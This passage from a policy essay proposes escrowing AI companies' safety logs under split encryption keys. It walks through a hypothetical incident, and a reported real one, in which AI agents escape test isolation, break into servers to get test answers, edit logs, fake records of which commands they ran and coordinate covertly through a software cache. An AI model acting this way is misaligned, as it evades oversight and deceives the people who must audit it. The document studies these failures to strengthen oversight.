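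Any three holders can work out the parabola and find the key where it crosses the vertical axis. For the first three holders, the calculation is 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. Two holders can't determine the key, because some parabola fits both of their points and any key they guess. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, so that two shares reveal nothing about the key.

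Threshold encryption lets the holders open a file without assembling the key. Brzuska, Klooß and Woo (2025) describe it as encryption that a set number of parties can undo together, while any smaller group learns nothing about the contents. Each holder applies a share of the key to the locked file and passes on the result. Fenwick can also lock each file separately, so that the holders can open one month of Larkfield's logs and leave the rest sealed.

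A split key can fail if too many holders lose their shares or if enough of them conspire. Requiring every holder to take part protects best against conspiracy, but it also means that one lost share makes the key unusable. The International Association for Cryptologic Research needed all three trustees to decrypt the votes in its 2025 election, and it had to nullify the election after one of them lost his key (Schneier, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). It then decided to require only two of the three (Slashdot, *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key*, 2025).

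Suppose that each holder has a 5% chance of losing a share during the life of a deposit, and a 5% chance of giving in to a bribe or a hacker. If these events are independent, the risks are:

| Holders needed | Chance that nobody can open the deposit | Chance that conspirators or thieves can open it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 14% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |

Requiring three of the five shares is a good compromise, but in practice failures are rarely independent. If all five holders keep their shares on the same brand of device, a single flaw could expose or destroy every share. The holders should use different equipment, and any three of them should open a harmless test file once a year, so that a lost share is discovered while the others still work.

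Holders will also retire or close over the decades. Shoup (2025) presents a simple scheme, suited to committees of up to about 13, that can pass fresh shares to a new group. The new shares do not combine with the old ones, but three former holders who had kept shares from the same earlier set could still open the old files together. When membership changes, Fenwick should therefore encrypt the files again under a new key and destroy the old copies. No arrangement of shares protects the deposit from three holders who obey a court order, so the escrow arrangement still needs legal rules on disclosure.

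### One incident, from deposit to findings

Every night, Larkfield's logging system sends the day's records to Fenwick without routing them through the safety team. On Friday, May 4, 2029, Larkfield starts testing an unreleased model's hacking skills with 2,600 AI agents, each of which is supposed to work alone. Over the weekend, some of them escape and break into a university's servers to look for the test's answers. On Tuesday they also get into the server where Larkfield keeps its logs. The university notices the intrusion on Wednesday, May 9, and traces it to Larkfield, which reports it to the state the next day.

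Fenwick immediately suspends the destruction of any Larkfield records. The panel appoints an investigator on Friday, and the court officer, the library and the nonprofit unlock the logs from March onwards. The investigator finds in the April records that the same model had tried a similar escape during training. A monitoring program had flagged the attempt, and an employee had closed the alert without comment.

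She then compares the deposited transcripts with Larkfield's own copies. In 41 cases, Larkfield's copy lacks commands that appear in Fenwick's. Fenwick had sealed the weekend's transcripts before the AI agents reached the log server, so she can show that someone or something edited Larkfield's copies afterwards. Wijk and colleagues had no such earlier copy. OpenAI collected its main record of the AI agents' messages on July 20, 2026, after some of the agents had gained administrator rights on the machines that held it. The investigators thought it unlikely that the agents had materially altered the messages but could not rule it out.

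At Larkfield she checks that the stored model matches the hash registered with Fenwick, and runs it 200 times in a sealed copy of the test. The model tries to escape in 31 runs. When she changes the instructions to say that the test has no stored answers, it tries in only two. This suggests that the model was trying to get the answers, although 200 runs in a copy can't reproduce everything that happened that weekend.

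The scheme fails when she asks how 2,600 isolated AI agents came to work together. Their transcripts show them exchanging messages and files through a cache, a temporary store for software they had downloaded. The cache is not on the list of records that Larkfield must deposit, and an automatic program empties it every Monday. By the time the university noticed the break-in, the contents had been gone for two days. She can recover short messages from the commands that sent them, but not most of the shared files, and she never establishes which AI agent proposed the attack.

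In the real incident, about 1,200 AI agents used a very similar hiding place. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the cache of a package store, a service that supplies software to other programs. OpenAI still had the cache when it investigated. Few people drafting a deposit list in advance would have thought to include it. A better rule would require Larkfield to copy every system its AI agents can write to as soon as it suspects an incident, but even this would have been too late for a cache that emptied on Monday.

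Fenwick would also preserve any false records it received. In at least 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, AI agents had made it look as if they had run a different command from the one they ran. All the examples the researchers found were small and easy to spot. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a safeguard in which every outside action must pass through a checkpoint that records the action before letting it proceed. Larkfield would have to run that checkpoint where its AI agents could not reach it.

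The investigator publishes her findings in August, including the closed alert and the missing files. Larkfield proposes 12 redactions, and the adjudicator accepts the four that would help someone repeat the attack. OpenAI had much more control over the 2026 report. It controlled the scope and terms of the visit and could redact anything that was not already public. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the AI agents' reasoning, though the private version contained more than 100. Wijk and colleagues nevertheless state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

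Reading the records also takes a great deal of computing. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to analyze about 1,300 very long transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They warn that the model made errors and tended to accept the AI agents' view of events. Larkfield's levy should pay for an investigator's computing so that she can use another company's model.

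### Thieves and spies

Fenwick's vault would be an attractive target because it would hold virus instructions and transcripts showing exactly how AI agents had escaped Larkfield's controls.

Organizations that handle AI companies' secrets already face such attacks. In March 2026, a METR researcher put an application online with a flaw that disabled its login page. An attacker found it, persuaded an AI agent to reveal an access key, and over three weeks used credits worth about $600,000. In May, hackers who seemed to want money, and possibly access to frontier models, probed METR's systems and tried to trick its staff. During the same period, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer could have exposed unpublished data, including some private-model data that staff had put in the wrong database. METR believes nobody took any sensitive information.

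The US courts did worse. Russian government hackers had access to the courts' records system for years, searched specifically for sealed files and stole some, according to Bloomberg News' *Russian Hackers Lurked in US Courts for Years, Took Sealed Files* (2025). They got in through stolen passwords and an outdated server. More than 20 federal courts later blocked all electronic viewing of sealed documents (Bloomberg Government, *Judiciary Restricts Access to Sealed Records After Cyber Hack*, 2025).

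These cases are a strong argument against a searchable online archive, but a weaker one against an offline vault with a split key. A thief who copied Fenwick's disks would still need three shares of the key to read them. The danger is greatest when Fenwick checks a new deposit or an investigator reads an old one, because the files are then readable. Opening only the relevant files, for a limited number of hours, reduces that danger without removing it. The remaining risk is a good reason to keep the weights out of the vault, and perhaps the few pages of a transcript that would be most useful to a terrorist.

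### An agent that depends on its clients

A holder that relied on Larkfield's business might overlook late deposits or warn Larkfield about a request. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor. They also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. The levy would reduce this dependence at Fenwick, especially if the certifying body, rather than Larkfield, chose which agent received Larkfield's records.

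Investigators who work by invitation depend on the companies they investigate, even when they take no fee. METR took no fee for its work at OpenAI, but Wijk and colleagues disclose that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. They write that this concern affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Fenwick would not need an invitation, because Larkfield's deposits would be compulsory. Fenwick might still grow too close to the certifying body that pays it, so another office should audit the payments.

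### What a sealed deposit proves

Larkfield could advertise that an independent agent holds its safety records, and customers might take this to mean that its models are safe. Casper and colleagues warn that poor audits can have a similar effect, creating false trust that reduces scrutiny. A deposit is weaker evidence of safety than a poor audit if nobody has read the records in it.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) offers a way to limit such claims. It gives 3 points to a record that passes every check, 2 if the record lacks technical proof of where it came from, and 1 to an unsigned log from the company. The evidence for a conclusion gets the score of the weakest record the conclusion depends on. Suppose Larkfield says it ran every required test and supports this with 2,000 transcripts that score 3 and one unsigned list of the tests. The evidence scores 1,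 because Larkfield could have left a test off the list.

Fenwick's yearly public statement should be just as limited. Fenwick might report that it received 412 of 415 expected files, that all 412 opened and matched their hashes, and that nobody checked whether their contents were true. The law should bar Larkfield from quoting the statement without that last clause.

### Storage by the government

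The simplest scheme might use a government archive instead of a private agent. The archive would not go bankrupt, need insurance or compete for clients, and intelligence agencies could help guard it. Wisconsin's election commission already holds voting-machine code itself.

The theft from the courts shows that government storage is not automatically safer. A federal judge told Congress in June 2025 that underinvestment had left the judiciary's systems "outdated and vulnerable", and the courts had begun to require a second proof of identity at login only the month before. But METR's experience shows that private organizations make basic mistakes too, so security alone is not enough to decide between government and private storage.

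Expertise is another difficulty. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* that the US government lacks institutions that can fully keep up with the technology. They want Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main AI testing office, at least $84 million a year. Storing sealed files takes much less expertise than evaluating models, but an escrow agent would still need some to check new deposits.

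The best reason for an outside holder is that the government has interests of its own. It may have approved the model, or its army may use the model, and the records could show that officials ignored a warning. The government could also search the files for purposes unrelated to safety. A split key deals with much of this problem, since whoever stores the encrypted files cannot read them. The state archive could reasonably take over Fenwick's vault, as long as government offices still held no more than two of the five key shares.

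### Publication in place of escrow

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would do away with most of the secrecy. It proposes "total research transparency" as part of a plan for the United States and China to regulate AI together. Roughly, everyone could see whatever a company's AI researchers can see and run any experiment those researchers can run. Model weights and customers' data would stay protected.

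The blog Planned Obsolescence makes the case from the experience of its author, who works at METR and helped produce its risk report on four AI companies. METR had to justify each question in advance by its link to the risk of misaligned AI, so it could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of the author compared METR's process to inspecting a building's security without blueprints and having to ask, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?" Companies could also redact their answers, and for months only a handful of METR staff could discuss them.

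Escrow would solve only part of this. Larkfield's investigator can read whole files without justifying each question, but she still can't show a puzzling transcript to a hundred outside experts. Publishing the transcript would let them all read it. Publication also protects records from deletion better than any vault, because thousands of people would have copies.

The post concedes that a very open system would require governments to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China. It predicts a more limited system built on outside auditing. Some of Larkfield's records, such as the virus transcripts, plainly should not be published, so even a very open system would need a safe place to keep them.

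Fist and colleagues take a middle position. They generally prefer public disclosure to reports that only the government sees, but would keep some sensitive material, including certain cutting-edge breakthroughs, from the public. They would let companies choose whether to publish technical trends, but legally require them to disclose how they manage risks.

Larkfield could immediately publish much more, including its test scores and the reasons for each release, which would leave Fenwick with fewer secrets to guard. Since commercial secrets lose their value with time, the law could also make the whole deposit public after ten years, except any passage that the adjudicator found would still help someone cause serious harm or would expose a private person.
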